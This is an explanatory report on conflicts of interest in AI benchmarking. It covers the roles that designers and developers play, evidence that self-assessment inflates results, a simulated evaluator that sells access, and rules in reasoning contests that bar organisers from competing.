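# Separating benchmark designers from the developers whose systems they assess

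## The roles in an AI benchmark and how they overlap

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used for comparing AI systems. The tasks may be exam questions, programming jobs or mathematical problems, and the rule turns each system's answers into a number. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 110 critical studies, traces the word to land surveying, where a groove cut in a surface marked a fixed point for measuring heights. Companies now advertise new models with benchmark scores, journalists use them to report on the state of the technology, and the European Union's AI Act gives them a role in judging whether high-risk systems are accurate and secure.

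A *designer* is a person or body that decides what a benchmark tests, writes its tasks or sets its rules. A *developer* is a person or body that builds a system the benchmark assesses. The people who produce benchmark scores often also build the systems being tested. One company may build an AI system, pay for the benchmark that assesses it, supply some of the questions and announce the result. Fully separating designers from developers is hard in a field with so few experts, so anyone who sets up a benchmark has to work out which overlaps do the most harm, and at which step.

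### From idea to published score

Suppose someone plans a benchmark of 300 new problems to find out which AI systems can do research-level chemistry. A *sponsor* pays for the benchmark and so decides whether it exists. The sponsor can also set conditions on which subjects it covers, who sees the problems and when the public learns of the arrangement. The *owner* holds the rights to the finished problems and can license them, share them with one company or withdraw them. The sponsor often becomes the owner, but only by contract.

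Next, a *rule-maker* decides what a score will mean. The rules cover whether a system may search the web, how many attempts it gets, and whether a half-right answer earns any credit. Two honest rule-makers can choose different rules and so rank the same systems differently.

A *task writer* then composes the problems and their answers, and whoever picks the final 300 from a larger pool can affect which system scores higher. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) describes the extreme case, a test set made only of items that one model solves and its rival fails. Milder selection can also create a lead. Suppose two systems each solve 700 of 1,000 candidate problems, 600 of them the same. Removing 50 of the 100 problems that only the second system solves puts the first ahead by 73.7 per cent to 68.4, even though every remaining question is sound and has a correct reference answer.

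The *custodian* holds the unpublished tasks and answers and controls access to them. A system that was trained on the problems can repeat the answers from memory, so one leak may spoil the whole test. A careful custodian therefore keeps a *held-out set* of tasks or answers that no developer receives, as an independent check on scores.

The *runner* gives each system the problems and records its answers. A runner that tests a system it did not build is a *third-party evaluator*. Small differences in prompts and formatting can change a score significantly, according to research that Eriksson and colleagues review. The *scorer* then marks the answers. This is routine when the answer is a number but takes judgement when it is a proof or a plan for making a molecule.

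A developer with a system in the comparison is a *competitor*. It chooses which version to enter, and that version can differ from the one it releases. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts that Meta put a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LM Arena, a public leaderboard, and released a substantially different one. The last role is the *publisher*, who decides which scores readers see and which rivals appear beside them.

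Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, sort such powers into two kinds. Design authority covers the rules, metrics and scoring methods and, at a lower level, the supply of tasks under someone else's rules. Infrastructure authority covers computing power, data, funding and access to the models. Different organisations can easily hold the two. In a 2025 international test of AI agents, researchers from Kenya's AI Safety Institute built tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise and its main testing. Across twelve African evaluation projects, Adan and colleagues found that design authority without infrastructure authority never gave more than partial independence. Their cases mostly concern dependence on foreign institutions and cloud providers, but the finding also applies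 to benchmarks that test closed commercial models. Even if the designers have no conflict of interest, they depend on access that the model's developer, a competitor on the benchmark, can withdraw.

### When a tie becomes a conflict of interest

A person or organisation has a *conflict of interest* when they have both power over a result and a tie that gives them a reason to favour one outcome. An enthusiast for one company who has no part in the benchmark therefore has no conflict, and neither does a scorer who doesn't care which system does best.

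Medicine has defined conflicts of interest in detail. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* (2009) distinguishes a primary interest, such as sound research, from a secondary one, such as money or recognition. A conflict depends on the circumstances, so it exists whether or not the secondary interest sways anyone. This definition is practical because outsiders cannot read motives and many professional decisions are close calls. Benchmarks also involve many close calls, such as whether a problem is ambiguous or an answer is near enough to correct.

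*Money* is the plainest source of conflicts of interest, whether it comes from shares, consulting fees or research grants. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many experts on the most advanced systems hold equity in the companies that build them. It recommends that a company's lead auditor own none of its equity directly, and that everyone else on the audit disclose their holdings.

Employees have a stake in their company even if they own no shares. The National Academies' *Policy on Committee Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2003) covers the committees that write the Academies' reports. It requires the interests of a member's employer to be weighed along with the member's own, and it ordinarily keeps a sponsor's employees off the committee.

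*Privileged access* can help a competitor without biasing anyone's judgement. The 2003 policy treats any interest that could create an unfair competitive advantage as a conflict, and applies this to confidential information that members see in their work. In a benchmark, the tasks are the confidential information. A chemist who checks the 300 problems and then selects training data for a developer has a conflict, even if the checking is unpaid.

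Experts disagree about whether *attachment* to one's own method or view is a conflict of interest. *Intellectual conflicts of interest among cardiology and pulmonology clinical practice guidelines* treats it as a real threat, because a panel member who wrote one of the studies under review probably believes its findings and wants to promote them. Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, object that researchers cannot give up their training and convictions. They argue that calling these conflicts makes conflicts seem so common that institutions stop managing the financial ones. They propose that a true conflict is something a person could in theory eliminate, for example by selling shares, and that it biases their judgement in a predictable direction. They also cite an analysis of American drug advisory committees in which every recusal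 for an "intellectual" conflict led to a decision that favoured industry.

These tests give conflicting results in some cases that matter for benchmarks. For example, the inventor of a prompting technique may have to decide which prompts a benchmark allows. She cannot undo her invention, but anyone can guess which way she will lean. The 2003 policy draws a more usable distinction. It classifies a published opinion as a bias, which a committee can balance with other members' opinions, and reviewing one's own work as a conflict when that review is the central purpose of the exercise. By that standard, a designer who prefers written proofs to multiple choice can stay, but a designer should not score her own system in the ranking.

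### Separation, recusal and disclosure

*Separation* is a standing rule that bars a person or organization from holding two particular roles. For example, no employee of a ranked developer may see the held-out set.

*Recusal* is one person's withdrawal from one decision because of a conflict of interest. In an example from the National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), a board reviews the plan for a study of a government programme, and an employee of the contractor that runs the programme stays out of that review.

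*Disclosure* means telling contributors, competitors or readers about a tie without removing it. Under the same 2025 policy, a member who recently advised a drug manufacturer may take full part in discussing a study of drug approval once the other members know about the tie.

Separation loses the most expertise because it excludes a person from a whole role, while recusal loses one person's help on one decision. Disclosure loses almost no expertise, but it leaves the person's stake and control unchanged. Bero and Grundy warn that people can treat disclosure as a moral licence to skip managing a conflict. Under any of these rules, conflicts rooted in conviction are harder to manage than financial ones. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) accepts disclosure and recusal as ways to manage financial conflicts, but describes political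 and ideological ones as harder to identify and contain.

*IBIB* (2026), a benchmark of AI systems for businesses, combines disclosure with a partial separation of designers from developers. All its authors work for Iterate.ai, a company that sells such systems, and they disclose this. They ranked eleven systems from other companies, entered none of their own, took no free or discounted access from vendors, and made a designated maintainer accountable for the answer key. Iterate.ai therefore cannot rank first in its own benchmark, but it still gains if its competitors do badly, and several of the eleven systems come from competitors.

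### Why the roles overlap in AI

As systems master older tests, designers need harder problems, which fewer people can write. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of specialist academic questions, needed the non-profit Center for AI Safety, the data company Scale AI and a consortium of hundreds of contributors. Expert time is scarce even on narrower subjects, and developers want to hire the same specialists. In *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), one designer of a mental-health benchmark said that clinical experts struggled to agree on what counts as harm, and that reaching agreement took training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of labelling.

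Developers also have the means to pay for benchmarks and a reason to want them. Industry's share of the biggest AI models rose from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021, according to figures that Eriksson and colleagues cite, and industry now has far more computing power, data and skilled staff than universities. Even taking a test can be expensive, with one estimate putting OpenAI's computing bill for a high score on one benchmark, ARC-AGI, at hundreds of thousands of dollars. University researchers get less credit for building datasets than for building models. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) argues that the rewards of a top score, which include prestige, citations and public trust, increasingly go to powerful laboratories with industry funding.

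People also move between the two sides. Of the five benchmark designers whom Li and colleagues interviewed, two had significant experience in both universities and industry. The sample is tiny and was drawn from the researchers' own networks and social media, so it shows only that such careers exist. Cooling-off periods slow this movement by making people wait before changing sides, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that they restrict careers and could make evaluators harder to recruit.

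### How many benchmarks come from developers

The best count of the overlap comes from Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*. They read the public announcements of all 139 models released in 2025 by eleven prominent developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The developers highlighted at least one benchmark in 112 of these releases, and 231 different benchmarks in total.

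Of the 231 benchmarks, 36 (16 per cent) came wholly or partly from a developer that then reported its own model's score on them. OpenAI highlighted ten of its own benchmarks. Just over half of the 36 dated from 2025, compared with 28 per cent of the whole list. Baack and colleagues interpret this as a rising trend. They may be right, but the difference could also arise if developers drop their own old benchmarks sooner than other people's.

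AI laboratories built or helped build some of the most popular benchmarks in the study. OpenAI made SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and MMMLU, a translation of an older academic test. It also worked with the academic creators of SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, to select the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Google researchers led the work on IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. All four rank in the study's top fifteen, and rival developers also report scores on them, so one developer's choice of questions helps determine how its competitors rank. The most popular benchmark, AIME 2025, is an American school mathematics contest whose organisers wrote it for people.

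Baack and colleagues also found that industry employed 43.9 per cent of the benchmarks' authors and universities 39.0 per cent. For benchmarks from 2025 that Western developers highlighted, industry's share was 64.5 per cent. These percentages are a poor guide to conflicts of interest because "industry" includes companies with no model in the comparison, and because the count covers individual authors, so one paper with hundreds of authors outweighs dozens of papers with few authors. About 8 per cent of the authors had more than one affiliation, and roughly a fifth of those were affiliated with both a university and a company.

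The figure of 36 is more informative, and it probably understates the overlap. It counts benchmarks that developers helped create, so it would miss one that a developer only funded, as OpenAI did with the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. It also leaves out the technical documents that accompany a release, where developers report many more tests. Bohacek once worked at Google DeepMind, whose parent company is one of the eleven developers, and discloses this in the paper.

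### Which pairings join a stake to control

The table lists common pairings of roles. "Yes" in the last column means one party has both a reason to want a particular result and some power over it.

| Roles in the same hands | Stake | Control | Both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitor and sponsor | A high score for its own system | Conditions on the money | Yes, unless the contract gives it no say and no access |
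| Competitor and owner | A high score for its own system | Sharing or withdrawing the tasks | Yes |
| Competitor and rule-maker | A high score for its own system | Attempts, tools, computing limits | Yes |
| Competitor and task writer | A high score for its own system | Choice of tasks, early sight of answers | Yes |
| Competitor and custodian | A high score for its own system | Access to the held-out set | Yes |
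| Competitor and runner | A high score for its own system | Prompts, settings, repeat runs | Yes |
| Competitor and scorer | A high score for its own system | Verdicts on doubtful answers | Yes, but with little room where a program checks the answers |
| Competitor and publisher | A high score for its own system | Which scores readers see | Yes, over the presentation only |
| Designer and scorer employed by a rival vendor that enters nothing, as in *IBIB* | Low scores for other vendors | Tasks, rules and marking | Yes |
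| Third-party evaluator as runner and scorer | Future work and continued access, a risk that *Frontier AI Auditing* raises | Test conditions and marking | Yes, if the developer can end the arrangement |
| Rule-maker and scorer with no tie to a developer | Possible attachment to a method | Rules and marking | Only if the ranking includes that method |
| Sponsor and publisher with no tie to a developer | None in who wins | Funding and presentation | No |
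| Task writer and custodian with no tie to a developer | None in who wins | Tasks and access | No |

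## How much the overlap distorts results

The pairings in the table show where bias can enter a benchmark. To measure how much does enter, someone with no stake in the systems has to test them again. The best measurements come from computational biology and statistics, where the people who invent a method usually also test it against competing methods.

### Methods tested by their inventors

Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky (2011), in *The self‐assessment trap*, surveyed 57 papers in computational systems biology whose authors had assessed their own methods. None of the papers presented its method as good but not the best. Journals and referees had demanded the comparisons, which forced authors to be "judge, jury and executioner". Most papers that claimed the best performance used only one or two measures of it. When authors used more than two, most methods fell short of the best on at least one.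 The survey doesn't show how many of the winning methods were actually the best, and Stolovitzky had some stake in the diagnosis because he co-developed the DREAM challenges, which set fixed tests for other people's methods.

*The self-assessment trap*, a 2011 post on the blog Simply Statistics, describes a genomics meeting where every speaker showed a table ranking their own method first and Bowtie second. The blogger concluded that Bowtie was the best. This is only an anecdote, but the reasoning is sound, because people's rankings of other people's methods are more informative than their rankings of their own.

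In *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*, Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster (2013) examined 55 papers, from seven journals, that compared methods for sorting data into categories. Forty-three introduced a new method, and none of these concluded that it was worse than the existing ones. About a third claimed general superiority, and the rest claimed a particular advantage or similar performance. The other 12 papers compared only existing methods, and five of those named no clear winner. Selective publication must explain part of this contrast, since inventors rarely write up a method that fails.

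Newer methods ought to be better on average if a field is progressing. Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021), in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, allowed for this by following the same pairs of methods from one paper to the next. They studied software that cleans up raw data from a chip for measuring chemical marks on DNA. Suppose the inventors of method B report that it beats an older method, A. Later, the inventors of method C compare C with both. They want C to win but have no reason to care whether B beats A, so their paper contains a neutral comparison of A and B.

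The team found 27 relevant studies and analysed them twice, first by each paper's overall ranking and then by each separate test within a paper. Ties counted as half a win.

| Unit counted | Newer method won, tested by its inventors | Newer method won, tested by others |
|---|---|---|
| Whole papers (19 pairs of methods) | 18 of 19 (94.7%) | 49.5 of 77 (64.3%) |
| Separate tests (28 pairs of methods) | 136.5 of 164 (83.2%) | 408.5 of 667 (61.2%) |

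A method no better than its rival should win half the time. The new methods were better by this measure, but when other people tested them, their margin above 50% was only about a third as large, falling from 45 to 14 percentage points in the first analysis and from 33 to 11 in the second.

These figures are rough. Buchka and colleagues did not search the literature systematically, and the person who read results from graphs, some of them ambiguous, knew which papers came from inventors. They recorded which method won but not by how much, and they could not calculate confidence intervals because many comparisons depended on one another.

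The gap may also overstate the inventors' bias, because outsiders can use an unfamiliar method badly. Boulesteix and colleagues suspect that methods get less care when they appear in a paper only as competitors. Even dedicated comparisons often leave methods untuned. *Meta-analysis of (single-cell method) benchmarks reveals the need for extensibility and interoperability* covers 62 benchmarks of software for analysing individual cells, and 66 per cent of them tried only the default settings. In more than 60 per cent, the authors had not helped develop any method tested, so a specialised field can find independent testers.

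Boulesteix and colleagues ask that a neutral comparison be the main purpose of its study, that the study's authors be reasonably neutral, and that they choose methods, data and measures on rational grounds. The authors can still have some connection with the methods, for example from using several of them as a consultant, but someone who published a new method six months ago is a weaker candidate.

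### Sponsored research in medicine

Medicine has far more data than computer science on how results vary with who paid for the study. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin, Bero and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Sponsored studies reported favourable results on effectiveness 1.27 times as often (95 per cent confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies reported favourable results on effectiveness, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 per cent of sponsored studies did.

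Sponsored studies did no worse on the usual checks of research quality, and did better on blinding. The bias may therefore lie in choices those checks don't cover, such as which rival treatment to test against and at what dose. Companies may also be good at choosing which treatments to put on trial, which would raise their success rate without any bias. The worry for benchmarks is that an auditor could confirm that everyone followed the rules and still approve a test whose rules favour one side.

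### Developers' scores and other people's

An AI version of the Buchka study would need many systems that both their developers and outsiders had tested on the same benchmark, but such systems are rare. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, assembled about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Of the 49,865 combinations of model and benchmark, 98.2 per cent had scores from only one party.

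Where different organisations had scored the same model on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5 per cent threshold in 94 of 181 groups (51.9 per cent). Among all the combinations that more than one party had reported, the share was only 7.2 per cent, so the rate depends heavily on what is counted. Neither figure measures how much developers' scores favour their own models, because a gap can run in either direction and can come from different prompts or from chance variation, which the threshold ignores.

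For the 180 combinations that both a developer and a third party had reported, third parties filled in 16.6 per cent of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of an answer, while developers filled in none. So when a developer's score is higher than a third party's, readers usually can't tell whether the developer used more generous settings. Scores that came only from developers were much more common on agentic benchmarks, which test multi-step work with tools, than on safety benchmarks (15.1 per cent against 0.8).

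These data cover developers who test their own systems, whoever designed the benchmark, so they are not direct evidence about developers who also write the questions.

### A simulated evaluator that sells access

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes an artificial market in which a conflict of interest can be switched on and off. The market has six AI companies, one evaluator, a regulator, the press, funders and 51 groups of customers, and runs for 40 monthly rounds. Published scores influence which company customers choose, but their satisfaction depends on what the company's system can actually do.

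With "evaluator capture" switched on, the evaluator becomes a business that charges the companies it ranks. A company can pay to submit several entries in a round and keep only the best score. Paying companies also get early access, which removes 70 per cent of the error in their beliefs about how a new benchmark weights different skills.

Extra submissions raise a score even if the system stays the same. If a system's true score is μ, the random variation between attempts has standard deviation σ, and the company makes N attempts, the expected best score is approximately:

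μ + σ√(2 ln N)

For ten attempts, the formula adds about 2.1σ. It overestimates the gain when N is small, and the exact figure for normally distributed scores is about 1.5σ, but even that can be enough to rank a system above a better one.

Dave and colleagues ran the market in two modes. In the simpler one, companies, funders and the regulator follow fixed rules. In the other, language models make their decisions. The measured effect of capture on competition went in opposite directions in the two modes. They measured competition with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares, which is 1 for a monopoly. Across 30 rule-based runs, capture raised the index by 0.041, a difference that chance could easily produce (p ≈ 0.20). In two language-model runs, it lowered the index by 0.019 and 0.039.

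The two versions also differed in who gained. The rule-based version suggested that capture would move customers towards companies that invest in safety, but in the language-model runs a company called Apex gained about eight percentage points of market share while cutting its safety spending. Dave and colleagues attribute the gain to Apex's ability to use the extra submissions and early access.

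In both language-model runs, capture widened the gap between published scores and customers' satisfaction, by 0.011 and 0.008. The design nearly guarantees this expected result, because keeping the best of several scores raises the published score without changing the system. The researchers also made early access strong enough for its effect to stand out from the noise, and they removed the usual delay in reporting scores. On the other hand, their limit of 10 or 12 submissions is well below the 27 variants that Meta privately tested on LM Arena, also known as Chatbot Arena. Two runs are too few to settle the disagreement over competition, and the size of the effects depends on settings that the researchers chose. The simulation is better evidence that capture could work this way than that it does so in practice.

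### Why a firm would pay to shape a test

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, treat influence over a benchmark as something a firm can invest in, much as it invests in research. Their model has two equations. The first gives the weight of each question:

ωⱼ = ωⱼ⁰ + λ ℓᵢ aᵢⱼ

- ωⱼ is the weight that question j finally carries in the score, and ωⱼ⁰ is the weight it would carry if nobody interfered.
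- ℓᵢ is the effort that firm i spends on influencing the design.
- λ is how susceptible the design process is to influence. It is zero if effort achieves nothing.
- aᵢⱼ shows whether question j favours firm i's strengths.

The second equation gives the firm's payoff, Πᵢ:

Πᵢ = R(sᵢ) − C(qualityᵢ, tuningᵢ) − κ(ℓᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the firm's score and R(sᵢ) is the reward it brings, such as sales or regulatory approval. C is the cost of investing in a better system (qualityᵢ) and in doing well on this particular benchmark (tuningᵢ). κ(ℓᵢ) is the cost of the influence. A firm gains by adding influence until the next unit costs more than the extra reward it brings. Esposito and Zhang conclude that the incentive to add influence grows with the stakes attached to the score and with λ.

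A benchmark might give programming and medicine a weight of 0.5 each. One firm's system solves 80 per cent of the programming questions and 40 per cent of the medical ones. Its rival's results are the reverse, so both score 60. If the first firm's effort adds 0.25 to the weight of programming, the weights become 0.75 and 0.5, or 60 and 40 per cent of the total. The first firm now scores 64 and its rival 56, although neither system has changed. A firm can get the same effect by having questions added or dropped, which Esposito and Zhang think is the more realistic form of capture.

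In the paper's equation for the score, question weights affect only how noisy the score is, and no term makes the score rise when favourable questions count for more. The worked example adds that effect by treating the score as a weighted average. The paper also gives no estimate of λ, so the model can't predict how much distortion to expect. It is still useful to someone writing rules because it separates two quantities they could change. Barring competitors from the design lowers λ, while attaching less money or regulatory weight to one score lowers the reward for influence, even if competitors still help design the benchmark.

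### Designers who lost on their own benchmarks

Developers do not always come first on the tests they build, even with a stake in the result and control over the test. OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025 to test AI systems on work from 44 occupations, using tasks written by experienced professionals. Other professionals compared the systems' work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. OpenAI published results in which Claude Opus 4.1, from the rival developer Anthropic, came first. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the human's on just under half of the tasks, against about two in five for OpenAI's GPT-5.

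*PaperBench* (2025), another OpenAI benchmark, tests whether AI agents can reproduce recent machine-learning research. In the main test, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0 per cent and OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2. The researchers then tried a set-up that stopped agents from finishing early and prompted them to work step by step, and o1 scored 24.4 per cent and Claude 16.1. The OpenAI team reported both results and suggested that the second set of prompts suited their own models better.

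So an honest designer can publish a result in which its own system loses, and can also reverse that result by changing the instructions. If OpenAI had reported only the second set-up, every number would have been accurate, but readers would have seen the opposite ranking. A loss by the designer's system also doesn't prove that the benchmark is unbiased, because a biased test can move a system from fourth place to second without making it the winner.

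### How honest people get flattering results

Some distortion is deliberate. Norel and colleagues mention authors who hide information or quietly cut corners. But most of the mechanisms these researchers describe don't require bad faith, so a rule aimed only at cheats would miss them.

Unconscious tuning happens during development, as inventors try an idea on the data they have, adjust it and try again. Each round fits the method a little more closely to those data. A developer that builds a benchmark alongside a model runs the same risk, because the team may keep adjusting the model on early versions of the tasks. Testing the model on tasks the team has never seen would reveal any gap between its performance on those tasks and on the benchmark.

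Selective reporting happens later, when someone decides which results to show. Christina Sauer extended an existing benchmark study to show how its results vary with choices such as how to treat missing scores and turn results into a ranking. She also showed how easily a researcher could exploit those choices. Selection can occur even when nobody exploits anything. Boulesteix and colleagues imagine ten teams with the same promising but useless idea. Eight get poor results and publish nothing, one gets lucky, and one tunes the method until it works, so readers see only two successes. Reporting on several measures helps, according to *Ten Simple Rules for Reducing Overoptimistic Reporting in Methodological Computational Research*, because few methods win on all of them.

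Of these sources of distortion, developers' better knowledge of their own systems is the hardest to call a bias. Developers look for a bug when their own method gives a strange result, but tend to accept a strange result from a rival's. They also know which settings suit their own method and may choose poor ones for the others. Their own score may then fairly reflect what the method can do in expert hands, while the rivals' scores are too low. Using an outside tester removes the favouritism but can also lose the expertise, so it may be better to let each developer choose the settings for its own system, within common limits.

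### Comparing ranks at home and away

Anyone with access to published scores can check whether a designer's system does unusually well on its own benchmark. The method adapts Buchka's paired comparison:

1. List the systems in the designer's benchmark, with their exact versions and settings.
2. Find benchmarks of the same skill that other people made, ideally from about the same date.
3. Keep only the systems that appear in all of them, and rank those again.
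4. Count how many rivals the designer's best system beats at home, and how many it beats elsewhere.
5. Repeat the count for the other systems, to see how much ranks normally move between benchmarks.

Suppose five systems are tested on four benchmarks, and the designer of one benchmark also built one of the systems. That system beats all four rivals on its designer's benchmark, but wins only 7 of 12 comparisons (58 per cent) on the other three. The gap is suspicious but weak evidence of bias, because if all five systems were equally good, the designer's would still come first by luck one time in five. Its chance of coming first on three separate benchmarks by the same designer would be only one in 125.

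Pooling benchmarks is therefore worthwhile, and large developers have built enough of them to make it possible. OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own in the 2025 announcements that Baack and colleagues read. A fair sample would also have to include the benchmarks OpenAI built but did not highlight, because companies have an incentive to advertise the ones they win.

A home advantage doesn't show what caused it. A company that cares about programming may train its models to program and also build programming benchmarks, and its models could then lead on its own benchmark because that benchmark measures something the others miss. The comparison also assumes that the other benchmarks are sound. If the same developer paid for them or supplied their questions, its system may do equally well on every benchmark, and the comparison will show no home advantage. Ranks also don't show the size of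 a lead, and they stay the same if a leak raises every system's score by a similar amount.

Some designers don't include their own systems in their benchmarks. Iterate.ai, for example, entered none of its own products in *IBIB*. In such cases, a reader can check whether the designer's closest commercial rivals rank lower on its benchmark than on benchmarks designed by others.

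## Deciding who may not compete

Anyone who sets up a benchmark has to decide early which people may not enter a system of their own. Contests in automated reasoning are useful models because many have written rules on this and the field is small. The entrants are programs, such as *solvers*, that work on logical problems like whether a piece of software can ever crash. Many of the people who know enough to run a contest also write programs that enter it. In *Competitions and Empirical Evaluations in Automated Reasoning*, Fichte, Järvisalo and colleagues report on an October 2025 meeting of people from 15 such contests. They describe organising a contest as "a tremendous amount of work", and a ban on competing makes the job even less attractive.

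### Barring every organiser

The SAT Competition tests solvers, which are programs that take a formula of true-or-false variables and either find values that make it true or prove that none exist. The last rule in the competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers* (2024) is "The organizers of this SAT Competition are not allowed to compete." The ICFP Programming Contest's *Rules* (2025) similarly admit anyone "except for the ICFP 2025 Contest organisers".

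This rule does little harm to the ICFP contest, a three-day programming event that is free to enter and open to teams of any size. The SAT Competition has far fewer entrants, with 26 sequential and 8 parallel solvers in 2025, and a few teams win many of the medals. A solver called Kissat won all three gold medals in the main track in 2024, according to the University of Freiburg's *SAT Competition 2024 Medals* (2024). Katalin Fazekas, one of Kissat's six authors, became an organiser the following year.

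Both rules apply only to the organisers, so their colleagues and students can still enter. Fazekas's five team-mates entered without her in 2025. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that they came first on formulas with no solution and second overall in the main track. Nothing suggests that she helped them, but a rule covering only organisers would not have removed her tie to their entry.

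Entrants can also be tied to an organiser through shared code. The Freiburg group described the runners-up in 2024 as descendants of earlier versions of Kissat, and 12 of the 22 sequential solvers plotted in the 2025 results have "Kissat" in their names. Barring every system that builds on an organiser's code would therefore remove most of the field. The same problem arises in AI benchmarks when several entrants have adapted one company's openly released model.

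### Barring people from one role or one track

The Model Checking Contest tests tools that analyse systems in which many processes run at once. One committee chooses the example systems, called models, and another runs the tools on them. Under the rules of the Model Checking Contest (2026), the first committee "will not submit tools themselves" and keeps its selection confidential until all the tools have been submitted. The rules do not bar the second committee from submitting tools.

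This arrangement bars only three people from competing, the three who know the new models in advance. Its weakness is that the two members of the other committee also have some control over the result. They handle crashes and other problems during the runs, so one of them could favour a tool without having seen any of the models early. Barring them as well would leave the contest with two fewer potential entrants.

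CASP, a contest held every two years in predicting the shapes of proteins and other large molecules, separates three roles. Its organisers collect structures that laboratories have not yet published and release the underlying sequences. Research groups then submit predictions, and independent assessors judge these without knowing who made them, as *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* describes. Assessors "cannot take part in the relevant parts of the experiment as predictors", according to CASP (2026). The word "relevant" limits the ban to the categories an assessor judges, so an expert who assesses RNA structures can still enter the category for small molecules that bind to proteins.

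Barring experts by track excludes each of them from one category instead of the whole contest. CASP can easily spare them in that category, since more than 100 research groups took part in 2024. Its published rule covers assessors but does not mention the five organisers. The organisers have less room to favour a method than most benchmark designers because experiments supply the answers, but they could still choose targets that suit one method.

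CASP also has a scientific advisory board, whose members include John Jumper of Google DeepMind, which developed the prediction system AlphaFold2. Advisory seats let benchmark designers draw on developers' knowledge, but they are safe only if the board does not see unpublished targets or pick the assessors.

Barring a developer only from the tracks its employees helped write works less well when all the tracks count towards one overall score. Suppose a developer's employee writes the chemistry part of a five-subject AI benchmark, and the developer's model is excluded from the chemistry ranking. If chemistry still counts towards the model's total, the conflict of interest affects the overall ranking. The organiser can exclude the model from that ranking too, or compare it with its rivals only on the other four subjects.

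### Running a system without ranking it

An *unranked entry*, often called *hors concours*, is a system that organisers run and report results for but that cannot win. This lets organisers include their own systems in the comparison without competing for the prize. The Model Checking Contest calls such entries "reference tools" and lets anyone submit one, even without its authors' consent. Its organisers also run the previous year's gold medallists this way, so readers can see whether the new tools are better.

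Each ranked tool in the Competition on Software Verification has a representative on the jury. Beyer and Strejček (2026) note in *15th Competition on Software Verification* that hors concours tools have none, so the teams behind these unranked tools lose a jury vote as well as the chance of a prize.

An entry that cannot win a prize may still affect which solver wins. The MiniZinc Challenge tests solvers on problems such as timetabling, and its organisers may enter their own systems. Under the rules published by MiniZinc (2026), these entries will "not be eligible for prizes, but still will modify the scoring results". They affect the results because the challenge uses a form of Borda count, in which a solver earns a point each time it gives a better answer than another solver. When two answers are equally good, the points depend on speed.

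Suppose solvers A and B compete on 100 problems, and A gives the better answer on 52 of them, so it wins by 52 points to 48. The organisers then add their own solver, C. If A beats C on 30 problems and B beats C on 40, the totals become 82 for A and 88 for B, so B takes the prize although neither A nor B has changed. Organisers can avoid this by calculating the ranking from the eligible entries alone. The problem doesn't arise when each score is the percentage of questions answered correctly, but organisers should check for it in any leaderboard built on head-to-head comparisons.

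MiniZinc's 2026 results list 17 entrants and put systems that the organisers entered under a separate heading, together with late entries. This is clear enough to anyone who reads the page, but it would do less to restrain a company, because companies advertise scores, and a score printed beside the winner's is nearly as useful for advertising as a medal. A designer who enters unranked therefore can't win the prize but can still benefit from a good score, and the designer's access to the tasks still casts doubt on that score.

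### Letting organisers compete

SMT-COMP, a contest for solvers that handle arithmetic and data structures as well as true-or-false variables, lets its organisers enter, with limits weaker than a ban. Under the rules in *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)* (Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik, 2026), organisers affiliated with an entrant withdraw from rulings on disputed problems, and the random seed used to select the problems excludes any number an organiser supplied. Solvers that the organisers add only for comparison cannot win.

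According to the rules, Jonáš helps develop the solver Q3B, and Kolárik develops OpenSMT and SMTS. A stricter policy that barred their teams would exclude all three solvers. SMT-COMP runs a division only if at least two teams have entered it, so losing one solver could cancel a division.

The title "organiser" also doesn't cover everyone with influence. Aina Niemetz and Mathias Preiner help maintain the public library from which SMT-COMP draws its problems, and they wrote the solver Bitwuzla. In 2026 an entry that combined Bitwuzla with another system came first in a parallel division, according to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026). A bar on organisers would not have applied to them, although they had no secret knowledge of the library's contents because it is open to everyone. A rule should therefore disqualify people based on their powers, such as choosing tasks or ruling on answers, instead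 of their job titles.

CHC-COMP, which tests solvers on a type of logical formula common in software checking, goes further than SMT-COMP. Its organisers, Bajczi and Britikov (2026), announced that two solvers they had contributed to, Golem and Theta, would take part. They wrote that this "does not present a conflict of interest" because every solver would run on all available problems.

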